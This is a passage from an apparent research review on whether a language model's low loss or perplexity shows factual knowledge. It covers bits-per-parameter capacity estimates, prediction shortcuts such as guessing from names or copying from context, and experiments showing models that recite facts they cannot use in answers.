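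Hu and Levy compared direct measurement with three styles of prompt, using six models and four tasks. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two endings, judge whether a sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences. Direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as prompting. The two methods also agreed less as the prompts and tasks moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failure on such prompts does not prove that a model lacks the ability being tested.

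This supports a limited use of loss for facts. If a model gives the fact tokens a high probability that neither guessing nor the preceding text can explain, it has stored something, even if it fails when asked. The study is less clear about how often models store facts but fail to give them when asked. One of its datasets consisted of 384 simple factual sentences, such as one stating that a butterfly has four large wings. But the models had to say which word should come next, and a direct question might be easier. The models also date from 2022 or earlier, and the prompts contained no solved examples, which often improve results.

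Direct measurement also requires access to the probabilities, which companies do not always provide. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probabilities of arbitrary tokens in one of its last models that still allowed it.

### From loss to bits per parameter

Because loss on an arbitrary fact converts directly into bits, researchers can add up the savings over a whole training set and estimate how much a model has stored. Each person in Allen-Zhu and Li's data has a pronoun, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study and an employer, which together carry 47.6 bits. The formula for the total is

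bits stored = N × log₂(N₀ / e^(p₁)) + N × log₂(S₀ / e^(p₂)).

N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million) and S₀ the number of possible combinations of details. p₁ and p₂ are the total losses in nats on a person's name and details, averaged over people. If the model predicts the details perfectly, p₂ is zero and each person adds the full 47.6 bits to the second term. If it only guesses, p₂ is 33 nats and each person adds nothing. The first term measures how much the model has learned about which names occur. With 100,000 people, this term comes to 10.6 bits per person for a perfect model, which would store about 5.8 million bits across both terms.

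Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could store about two bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times in training, and about one bit after 100 times. At two bits per parameter, storing the 5.8 million bits would require a model of about 2.9 million parameters.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to random strings of 64 tokens. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each string carries 704 bits, and the amount the model has stored is 704 minus its total loss on the string, measured in bits. As the researchers added more strings, the total stored in a given model rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

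Ordinary text is harder, because a model may predict some of it, such as the result of a calculation, without having memorised it. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the model being tested with a reference model, usually one trained on much more text, and count only the bits by which the tested model predicts a passage better. This is the kind of baseline that step 4 needs, but it measures something slightly different. The reference model has probably also learned any widely reported fact, so the subtraction removes that fact from the count even if the tested model knows it.

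The number of bits per parameter varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and a different family of small models, and found 0.78 bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest network that could completely memorise a set of random triples. They found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, and fewer for smaller sets.

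Basareh and colleagues nevertheless dispute that a model's size must grow in proportion to the number of facts. In their experiments, the width of the network grew only with the logarithm of that number. But the width doesn't account for the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token and made up 99 per cent of the parameters in the largest case. The facts in that case amount to about 700,000 bits. The 4,617 parameters outside the table could hold at most 148,000 bits at 32 bits each, so the table must have stored most of the information.

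Capacity estimates give a rough upper limit on how many facts a model of a given size can store, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) works backward from the facts models can recall to estimate their size. Capacity estimates do not show that a model can use the facts it has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li found a capacity only slightly below two bits per parameter when the training data had a single biography of each person, with fixed wording, but models trained this way can answer almost no questions about those people.

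## Ways to predict factual text without knowing the fact

Step 4 of the argument holds that a model could predict a fact's tokens only if it had the fact. This step fails wherever some other rule predicts the tokens almost as well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such shortcuts from different areas of machine learning, all of them rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. In its simplest example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing once position no longer matched shape. It had learned to use position, and nothing in the training pictures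 indicated that it should use shape instead.

Measuring loss on fresh text from the same source can rule out memorisation of the exact words, but a shortcut that worked on the training text will usually work on the fresh text too. To expose the shortcut, researchers need cases in which it and the fact lead to different answers. Geirhos and colleagues argued that larger datasets do not solve the problem, because they contain systematic patterns too.

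### Guessing the commonest answer

The simplest method is to ignore the subject and give each possible answer a probability that matches its frequency in the training text. After "was born in", for example, a model can predict each city according to how often it appears in that position. No model can do better on average without information about the individual, so training tends to produce this rule first. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on invented biographies and tracked its loss on people's details. The loss quickly fell to the lowest level possible from answer frequencies alone. It stayed there for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and fell further only when the model began to learn about individuals.

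*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested how much BERT relied on common answers. The paper used a second test with the same relations as Petroni and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank test, but with every answer to a relation equally frequent, so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 2 per cent of the time instead of 22. The accuracy of BERT's larger version fell from 30.4 to 16.5 per cent. The five answers it gave most often for each relation still made up 52 per cent of its predictions, although the five most common correct answers now covered only 8 per cent of the questions.

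They also hid the subject, leaving sentences such as "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions correlated above 0.6 with those it made when the subject was included. The prompt "X was born in Y" even produced the right place of work for 40 per cent of people, compared with only 11 per cent for "X used to work in Y", because the cities BERT tended to predict after "born in" happened to match the test answers more closely.

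Accuracy may also have fallen partly because a test with evenly spread answers contains more rare ones, which BERT had probably seen less often. An accuracy of 16.5 per cent is also far above what always giving the same answer would achieve, so BERT was using something about the subject, which could be the fact or the subject's name.

### Guessing from a name

Suppose that 80 per cent of the people in a dataset with Italian-looking names have Italian as their native language. A model that has learned only this pattern can give "Italian" a probability of 0.8 for all of them. Its loss will be 0.22 nats for the native Italian speakers and, if it puts the other 0.2 on the right language, 1.61 for the others, for an average of 0.50. Giving 20 languages equal probability would produce a loss of 3.00 nats for each person. Using the name therefore removes most of the loss, and for four people out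 of five the model's prediction looks much like knowledge of their native language.

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) found that BERT guessed some facts from names. It correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. To measure the effect, they first removed the questions in Petroni and colleagues' test whose answer was part of the subject's name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. The accuracy of BERT's smaller version fell from 29.2 to 22.3 per cent. They then asked BERT which languages, countries or cities each part of a person's name was common in. When they removed the questions whose right answer was among its top three, accuracy fell to 20.2 per cent.

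Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that received a separate code for each person or thing instead of the spelled-out name. Its accuracy fell only from 29.1 to 28.2 per cent on the remaining questions, so the names are a more likely explanation for ordinary BERT's drop than those questions being harder.

Models that predict the next token also guess from names, as BERT does when it fills in blanks. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models about people with invented names. The models could not have stored facts about these people, yet each gave thousands of confident answers. An answer counted as confident if it was among the model's three most probable for at least five wordings of the question. Consistency across wordings therefore does not rule out guessing from the name, because every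 wording contains the same name.

Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 statements that other researchers had treated as facts known to GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on a name or some other surface cue. Separately, 365 statements had subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised anything about them. Both counts are estimates, since nobody can directly observe how the model produced a given answer. Saynova and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to judge what it was likely to have memorised.

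### Copying from earlier in the document

An encyclopedia article may give someone's birthplace in its first sentence and again in a section on her early life. When the model predicts the second mention, it can copy the city from the first, which the scorer has supplied. The loss on the second mention will be very low whether or not the weights contain the fact, and each further mention lowers the average loss.

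Cao and colleagues measured how much a retrieved paragraph helps BERT by placing one in front of each question. Where the paragraph contained the answer, accuracy rose from 34.8 to 64.1 per cent. Where it did not, accuracy fell from 25.4 to 23.3 per cent. Even when the researchers blanked the answer out of the paragraphs, accuracy over the whole test rose from 30.4 to 35.7 per cent, mainly because BERT could often predict the missing word from the rest of the paragraph.

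Copying can also override an answer that the model would otherwise get right. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, took questions that BERT had answered correctly and put one misleading word before each. BERT completed "Birds can ___" with "fly", but "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". When the misleading word was a plausible wrong answer, accuracy fell by more than half in seven of the eight groups of questions. Putting twenty neutral sentences between the misleading word and the question only partly reduced the effect.

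These experiments support measuring the loss on the first mention of a fact, before anything in the document reveals it. Even that is not always enough, because a model trained on biographies with a fixed sentence order can come to depend on earlier sentences unrelated to the fact.

### Ignoring the relation

A model could predict the last word of "Dante was born in Florence" merely because "Dante" and "Florence" often occur together. Its loss on this sentence would be low, but it would also tend to complete "Dante died in" with "Florence", and he died in Ravenna.

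Kassner and Schütze tested whether BERT takes account of negation by adding "not" to the sentences in Petroni and colleagues' test. For most groups of questions, the rankings of possible answers before and after the change had a correlation above 0.85. In the largest group, BERT's first choice stayed the same 45 per cent of the time. BERT also gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "Birds cannot" than after "Birds can". Kassner and Schütze suggest that negated sentences are so rare in ordinary text that ignoring "not" adds little to a model's loss. BERT could learn the distinction when it was taught directly. In an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, training BERT from scratch to fill in missing words gave 20 per cent accuracy on new sentences, but fine-tuning it to label sentences true or false gave 100 per cent.

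The problem persists in recent models. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight of them questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" after the models had answered the ordinary version correctly. The models repeated the original answer in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. On one set of general factual questions, GPT-5.6 Luna did so 45 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 34 per cent. Because few people would ask such a question, a model may sometimes answer the one it infers the user meant, but this is unlikely to explain all the errors.

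These models may still know the capital of Spain. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it. Their analysis of the networks suggests that "not" works by suppressing the original answer, which fails when support for that answer is strong. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found parts of open models that handled negation correctly, and later parts that favoured simple shortcuts. Disabling those later parts greatly improved the models' answers. So failure on a negated question shows that a model has not used the fact properly in that sentence, but the model may still have stored it. The test is more useful for showing that low loss on the positive sentence does not guarantee proper use of the fact in other sentences.

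### When the true prefix does most of the work

Teacher forcing, in which the scorer supplies the true preceding tokens, can create shortcuts of its own. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated this with a puzzle in which several separate paths lead outwards from one starting point. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. In a small example, the two paths are

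7 → 12 → 45 → 3
7 → 30 → 88 → 61

and the goal is 61, so the right answer is 7, 30, 88, 61. The next table shows what a model needs in order to predict each number after the 7 when the scorer supplies the true path up to that point.

| Number to predict | Path supplied | A rule that predicts it | Loss under the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 | Trace the path back from 61 to the start | 0.69 (a guess between 12 and 30) |
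| 88 | 7, 30 | Find the connection that begins with 30 and copy its other end | about 0 |
| 61 | 7, 30, 88 | Find the connection that begins with 88 and copy its other end | about 0 |

Only the first choice requires the model to work out where the paths lead. A model that guesses the first choice and looks up the rest has an average loss of 0.23 nats per step. On paths with 20 steps, its average loss would be 0.035 nats and its perplexity 1.04, close to the perfect score of 1, yet it would still take the wrong path half the time.

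Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that learning the look-up rule makes it much harder for further training to correct the first choice, even though that choice is the only remaining source of loss. The model could have learned from the later numbers how the path fits together, but once it can copy them, they produce almost no error to learn from. The first number depends on a whole chain of look-ups, and a chain with one wrong link is no better than a guess, so training provides no sign of partial progress. Five links with ten possible operations each would give 100,000 chains to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the look-up rule the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

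The researchers trained two transformers and Mamba, a network of a different design, on up to 200,000 of these puzzles, until the models predicted every number in the training paths correctly. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as they would have by choosing among the available directions at random. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, the models followed the wrong path to its end almost every time, except on some graphs with many paths.

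Even models trained from scratch could solve the puzzle when they wrote the answer backwards, from the goal to the start, which turned every step into a look-up. This rules out the explanation that the task was beyond them. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried replacing the true earlier steps with a meaningless token during training. This worked on some of the easier puzzles, but in most cases the models could not even fit the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) calls Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation a hypothesis, though it reports further evidence that teacher forcing is responsible.

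Recalling a fact does not usually require planning, so the puzzle does not show that models fail to learn facts in this way. But the effect on the average loss also applies to any answer that takes several tokens. Suppose someone studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a model gives "Massachusetts" a probability of only 0.05 but each of the next three words 0.99. The average loss over the name is 0.76 nats, or a perplexity of 2.1, which looks respectable, but the model would give the full name only about 5 per cent of the time. Adding up the losses, as Allen-Zhu and Li do, gives 3.03 nats and reveals the problem.

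### Memorised text and text that is merely likely

A model can also predict the fact tokens because it has memorised the exact string, which rewording the text would reveal. But a high probability for a passage from the training data does not prove that the model memorised it. If "John Doe" follows "The murder was committed by" in a training document, a model may predict the name because it is a common placeholder, and would have done so without seeing the document.

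Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, separate the two explanations with Bayes' rule. If p is the opening of a passage and s its continuation, then

P(s | p) = P(p | s) × P(s) / P(p).

P(s | p) can be high because s is common everywhere, which makes P(s) large, or because s is closely tied to the opening p. To separate these cases, Tiwari and colleagues divide P(s | p) by P(s). They estimate P(s) by averaging the probability the model gives s after each of 5,000 random passages from its training data. Suppose s has a probability of 0.2 after its own opening. If its average probability after the random passages is 0.05, the ratio is only 4, but if that average is 0.0001, the ratio is 2,000 and memorisation is a much better explanation.

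They applied this test to Llama and OPT models on text from the models' own training data. For the largest models, 55 to 90 per cent of the sequences that an ordinary test labels memorised were statistically common. The proportion was highest for names of people, places and organisations, which are often what a model must predict in a factual sentence. Even among passages that occurred only once in the training data, about 40 per cent of those labelled memorised were common in this sense. Larger models reproduced more training text, but a smaller share of it counted as memorised.

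The exact percentages depend on two thresholds. The ordinary test counted a four-token name as memorised if its probability exceeded 0.01, which allows an average loss of up to 1.15 nats per token. A stricter threshold might have included fewer common names. The researchers set the second threshold, for the ratio, using examples they considered easy to predict. To check the ratio, they retrained a small model without each of 50 passages in turn and measured how much its predictions worsened. The decline had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratio, so the ratio is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for retraining.

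A model may still know the fact in a "common" passage. One of the low-scoring passages continues "special prosecutor" with "Leon Jaworski", who held that post during the Watergate affair. A model might predict his name because it has learned from many documents that he held the post. The test shows that the prediction did not depend on one memorised passage, but not whether it came from knowledge of the fact or from a looser association.

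Low perplexity in a model's own text is not a reliable sign of copying either. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had a 6.9-billion-parameter model continue 160 Wikipedia extracts on specialised subjects, five times each. They then searched the model's training data for runs of six tokens in which the model had given every token a probability of at least 0.9. They found exact matches for only 41 per cent of these runs, although differences between tokenizers may have hidden some matches. About 21 per cent of the runs repeated part of the prompt.

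### Whether low perplexity depends on the right words

One way to look for shortcuts is to check which words account for a difference in perplexity. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, gave four open models pairs of sentences that differed in one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". If a model prefers the first sentence because of its grammar, most of the difference in perplexity should come from the pronoun. In a control test with lists of nonsense words and one real word, the word that changed accounted for nearly all of the difference in perplexity.

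In the two grammar tests, the decisive words accounted for at most half of the difference. In a test of ambiguous sentences, they accounted for more of it, and sometimes all. Models that chose the right sentence more often did not rely more on the decisive words. Prins and colleagues conclude that the models were also using other cues, and that accuracy overstates their linguistic skill.

That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Changing one word also changes the context for every word after it, so some of the difference should appear later even in a model that has learned the grammar perfectly. The tests also concern language and social stereotypes, so they don't directly test knowledge of birthplaces or dates. But they are relevant to comparisons between true and false statements, such as Zibakhsh and colleagues' test. A model may assign a higher probability to the true continuation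 because of the words that state the fact or because of an accidental difference in phrasing, and we can't tell which from the total alone.

### Are these shortcuts really a problem?

Defenders of loss can correctly reply that a good guess reflects real knowledge. Someone who expects a person called Ceccaldi to speak Italian has learned something true about names, and a model that makes the same guess has learned it from its training text. But this is knowledge about a population, and step 4 concerns a particular fact. Zucchet and colleagues separate the two by calculating the loss of an ideal guesser and crediting the model with knowledge of individuals only when the model's loss is lower. This calculation is straightforward for invented people, because the researchers chose how often each answer would occur. For real people, nobody knows exactly how much an ideal guesser could infer from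 a name, an occupation and a few dates.

The reply is stronger for well-known subjects than for obscure ones, because current models have seen a lot of text about well-known subjects and have less need to guess. The experiments on names used BERT, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, so they do not show how often the newest models still rely on this shortcut.

A second reply is that varied training text makes many shortcuts less useful. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. They trained two small models on biographies of invented people and checked whether each model got the first token of a detail right. With one biography per person, the models were right about 96 per cent of the time on the training text but only 14 to 15 per cent of the time on new wordings. With five differently worded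 biographies per person, they scored about 95 per cent on both. A mathematical analysis of a simplified model suggests that when the same phrase appears with many different answers, training shifts the model's attention from the phrase to the person's name, because the phrase is a poor guide to any one answer.

Widely reported facts appear on the web in many wordings, so the second reply probably applies to current models' knowledge of them. It applies much less to continued pre-training on a few new documents, where a fact may appear in only one form and developers are especially likely to rely on falling loss. Rewording also cannot remove a shortcut that depends on a person's name, because all five biographies contain the name. This is harmless in an invented population, where names are unrelated to other details, but among real people, a model could learn from every version of Daniel Ceccaldi's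 biography and still predict the wrong language from his surname.

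## Facts that a model can recite but cannot use

When no shortcut explains a model's low loss on a fact, the model must have stored something about it. Step 5 of the argument equates this with knowing the fact in the usual sense, which includes being able to answer a question about it. In experiments with invented facts, some models could recite a text almost perfectly but still got nearly every question about it wrong.

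### One biography or five

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li ran one such experiment with 100,000 invented people. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, picking each sentence from about 50 templates. The sentences gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city, always in that order. The person's full name appeared only at the start.

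Allen-Zhu and Li trained a transformer with 124 million parameters on only these biographies, for 540 passes. By the end, it predicted the first token of each detail correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, so its loss on those tokens was almost certainly very low. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half, counting only exact matches as correct. The model had been trained on a biography of everyone in the test but on no questions about them. It therefore could not have memorised the answer to a similar question about the same person, a possibility that is hard to rule out for models trained on the web.

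The model could learn the answers for the people in the fine-tuning data almost perfectly, but for people not in that data it got only 9.7 per cent right. Even that average overstates how well the model did on most questions, because 5.5 points came from birth dates, which directly followed the name and which the model got right 33 per cent of the time. Always answering "New York" would get 13.7 per cent of the employers' cities right.

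A model with 682 million parameters and 1,350 passes through the biographies did no better. Nor did the model seem to have forgotten the biographies during fine-tuning, since accuracy rose only slightly with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. Changing the biographies made much more difference:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about people not in the fine-tuning data |
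|---|---|
| One, with sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they counted complete details instead of first tokens. On new wordings, their two models were right less than 3 per cent of the time after training on one biography per person, and more than 80 per cent of the time after training on five. Accuracy on first tokens can also be misleading. With one biography per person, the smaller model, Pythia-160M, predicted nearly all the first tokens of the details in the training text but got only 9 per cent of the complete details right. Allen-Zhu and Li found little difference between the two measures in their models.

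The same gap between reciting and answering matters for privacy. *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* reports that models that had memorised invented personal information more exactly did not necessarily reveal more of it in conversation. Some smaller models revealed more than larger ones because they were better at processing what they had learned.

### What the model attaches a fact to

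To find out why the questions failed, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, small classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activations. They tested whether a probe could identify a person's employer at the point just before each detail in the biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe was right about 2 per cent of the time, hardly better than always guessing the most common employer, until the token immediately before the employer's name, where it was right almost every time. In the model trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was right almost every time from the first position, when the model had read only the person's name.

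The first model had learned something closer to "a person born on October 2, 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta" than to "Anya Briar Forger works at Meta". There are 67,200 × 200, or 13.4 million, possible combinations of birth date and birth city, so fewer than 1 per cent of the 100,000 people share both with anyone else. These two details identify a person almost as well as a name does, and a model that relies on them can reach the same loss as one that relies on the name. Teacher forcing hides the difference because it supplies the earlier sentences, whereas a question contains only the name.

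Allen-Zhu and Li also gave the models only a name and tried to read each detail from the activations. The probe's accuracy closely matched the models' accuracy on questions. In another version of the data, they kept certain sentences in a fixed order, such as the birth date before the birth city, but shuffled everything else. A probe could identify the birth city much more reliably once the text had given the birth date. Fixing the order of even one pair of sentences can therefore weaken the link between a fact and a name.

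Repeating the full name in every sentence strengthens that link. With single biographies in the standard order, this change alone raised the accuracy of the early employer probe from about 2 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, found a similar effect in ordinary prose. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and recorded every mention of each person or thing, including indirect ones such as "the team". The models learned facts better from text that used the name.

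The problem is probably milder in models trained on the web. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model on questions about that group only. Accuracy on the people with single biographies rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although their biographies had not changed. Text about celebrities, whom many writers describe in many ways, may similarly help a model learn about obscure people. But the varied text had to resemble the biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li used a general collection of Wikipedia articles and books instead, the model still did poorly on the questions.

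### New documents and the "perplexity curse"

Developers who want to update a model usually start with one that has already been trained on many questions and answers. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tested this more realistic case with Llama 2. They collected the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about 2023, which were mostly new to the model, and had other language models write roughly five questions on each. They then trained Llama 2 on the articles and tested it on questions about 256 films. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

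| Condition | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| After training on the articles | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| After instruction tuning as well | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Before training, with the article supplied | 72.2 | 78.2 |

The smaller model's perplexity on the articles had fallen to 1, so it could predict them almost perfectly. Yet training and instruction tuning together improved its score only a third as much as giving it the article to read did. Jiang and colleagues call this the "perplexity curse". The last row is a fairer upper limit than 100 per cent, because exact matching rejects correct answers that use different words.

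During a single training run, accuracy rose steadily as perplexity approached 1, so lower loss still meant that the model could answer more questions. Once perplexity reached 1, it could not reflect further improvement. Among runs that all ended at a perplexity of 1, those with more passes through the articles or larger weight updates usually produced better answers, provided the updates were not too large. More training also made the model forget some of what it already knew.

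Jiang and colleagues tested some other explanations. Including the articles in the instruction-tuning data, to prevent forgetting, left accuracy at 30.2 per cent. In another run, they halved the weight in the loss of all words except those that were answers to questions. This did not help either, which suggests the failure is not just the averaging problem in step 3.

They suspect the cause is how documents present facts. The article on *Oppenheimer* names the editor in the middle of a paragraph, in a sentence that does not mention the film, while the question asks who edited *Oppenheimer*. Training the model on questions before it read the new articles helped considerably. In the best version, the model learned questions about other films, then those questions along with the articles that answered them, and finally the new articles. This raised the smaller model's accuracy to 48.1 per cent.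 Allen-Zhu and Li had seen an even larger effect when they mixed questions about half of the people into training from the start. Their model then correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half, though it had seen only one biography of each person.

### Facts late in a document

In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) also trained Llama 2 on articles about recent films, and recorded which sentence answered each question. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 40.9 per cent of questions about the first sentence of an article but only 6 to 12 per cent of those about later sentences. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 65.3 per cent and 22 to 28 per cent.

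First sentences often state simple facts, such as who directed the film, so position may not explain the whole gap. To isolate the effect of position, Saito and colleagues moved each article's first sentence further down, trained new models on the altered articles and asked the same questions. Accuracy fell when the sentence came later, even though perplexity on the altered articles was almost exactly 1 in every case.

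Saito and colleagues then measured perplexity on the moved sentence alone, without the sentences that had preceded it in training. Perplexity was higher for sentences that had come later in the document, similar to the pattern for accuracy. This is useful for anyone who wants to keep using loss, because leaving out the earlier sentences revealed a problem that perplexity on the full document did not show, and the measurement takes equally little compute.

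Doubling the length of training improved answers about the first sentence but had little effect on answers about later ones. Replacing some of the tokens in the training text with random ones, while still requiring the model to predict the correct next token, helped more. The model could then no longer depend on the exact preceding words, and the smaller model's average accuracy across positions rose from 14.9 to 30.4 per cent. Adding four rewritten versions of each article raised it only to 21.9 per cent. ChatGPT, which rewrote the articles, rarely changed the sentence order, and Allen-Zhu and Li's results also suggest that new wordings help much less when the order stays the same.

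### Recall during continued pre-training

Mousavi and colleagues tracked recall throughout training. They took 9,171 Wikipedia pages from the training data of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and replaced them with their January 2025 versions. They then trained OLMo and two Llama models on the updated pages with LoRA. After every pass, they asked the models 1,000 questions about 100 people and places, and scored each answer by the share of the correct answer's words it contained. The basic method gave the following results.

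| Passes | OLMo 7B: perplexity | OLMo 7B: recall | Llama 8B: perplexity | Llama 8B: recall | Llama 1B: perplexity | Llama 1B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not given | 41% | not given | 52% | not given | 30% |
| 2 | 8.28 | 45% | 7.16 | 52% | 11.66 | 35% |
| 4 | 8.05 | 41% | 6.54 | 48% | 11.06 | 40% |
| 6 | 7.89 | 39% | 6.12 | 51% | 10.73 | 40% |
| 8 | 7.76 | 38% | 5.80 | 51% | 10.49 | 40% |
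| 10 | 7.65 | 35% | 5.56 | 51% | 10.30 | 40% |

Perplexity fell steadily in all three models, but recall changed differently in each. The version of OLMo with the lowest perplexity had the worst recall in the table. Discouraging large changes from one pass to the next raised OLMo's best recall to 49 per cent, after two passes, but recall fell to 42 per cent after ten. When Mousavi and colleagues trained the smallest model for 100 passes on only the main page about each person or place, recall peaked at 37 to 38 per cent within five passes and then dropped to between 20 and 23 per cent, lower than before training.

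These results are good evidence against using perplexity to decide when to stop training, but weaker evidence that the facts disappeared from the weights, because the models were trained on unformatted articles and may have become worse at following instructions. Their scores on general multiple-choice tests also fell early. After ten passes, the smallest model got 27 per cent on a test with three options per question, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often failed to answer in the required form. A model with that problem would do badly on questions about the pages even if it had stored every fact in them.

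The study also has narrower limits. Its largest model had 8 billion parameters, LoRA changed only part of each network, and perplexity never came close to 1. Counting shared words is a crude way to score answers, and OLMo scored only slightly above 60 per cent even when given the right page. But Gottesman and colleagues found that their models learned and forgot facts during ordinary pre-training too, and did more of both with facts that appeared often.

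### The reversal curse

Some questions fail because they ask for a fact in the opposite direction from the text. Berglund and colleagues (2023) called this the reversal curse: a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". The formula for loss makes this unsurprising. Suppose a model has low loss on the sentence "Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross". It must then give a high value to

P(Cody Ross | Gene Finley's mother is).

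To answer "Who is Cody Ross's child?", it needs a high value for

P(Gene Finley | Cody Ross's child is),

which is not part of the loss on the original sentence. That loss does include the tokens of Gene Finley's name, but the model predicts them before it has seen Cody Ross's. Unlike a question about a related fact, the reversed question requires no extra information about either person. A model that cannot answer it therefore fails the "every wording" definition of knowledge, unless one counts the two directions as different facts.

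The example comes from *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2026), which describes later work showing that fine-tuning usually does not fix the problem unless the training data includes reversed examples. In the paper's own test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary fine-tuning produced correct reversed answers 1 per cent of the time. After the model had memorised facts about mothers, training it on the reversed form of some of them raised its accuracy at reversing the rest from 0 to 26 per cent. When the prompt contained the original fact, the model always reversed it correctly. The model could apply the relation between mother and child, but usually could not retrieve the stored fact from the mother's name.

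Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model could combine two facts, such as who someone's mother is and where that person studied. Accuracy was 14 per cent after anywhere from zero to 15 passes of memorising the facts about mothers, and 36 per cent after 20. On a multiple-choice version, accuracy never exceeded 16 per cent. When the prompt contained both facts, the model was right 95 per cent of the time.

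### Making memorised facts usable

Wu and colleagues' main experiment gives the best reason to think that memorised facts can be useful. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise 100 invented facts for each of five relations, with a meaningless token in place of the words that express the relation. For one fact, the training text contained only Gene Finley's name, the token and Cody Ross's name. After 20 passes, the model answered ordinary questions and completed sentences correctly 36 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues then trained it for a single pass on half of the facts, using one normal wording for each relation. Accuracy on ten other wordings rose to 76 per cent.

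The model also improved on the facts that the second stage left out. In the wording used for training, the average probability of the right answer for those facts rose from 0.18 to 0.79. Since the second stage could not have taught these facts, they must already have been in the weights. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, also improved substantially, and the Qwen model could answer in languages that the second stage had not used.

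The more thoroughly a model had memorised the facts, the more accurate it was on new wordings after a little further training. The next table shows the results for 100 facts about authors. The last column gives accuracy on new wordings after one further pass over half of the facts.

| Passes spent memorising | Probability of the answer after the meaningless token | Later accuracy on new wordings |
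|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 35% |
| 6 | 0.94 | 89% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 98% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 98% |

Here low loss on the memorised text was a very good sign that the model would soon be able to answer questions. Even one fact in one wording was enough for the second stage if the model trained on it eight times. Accuracy then reached about 75 per cent.

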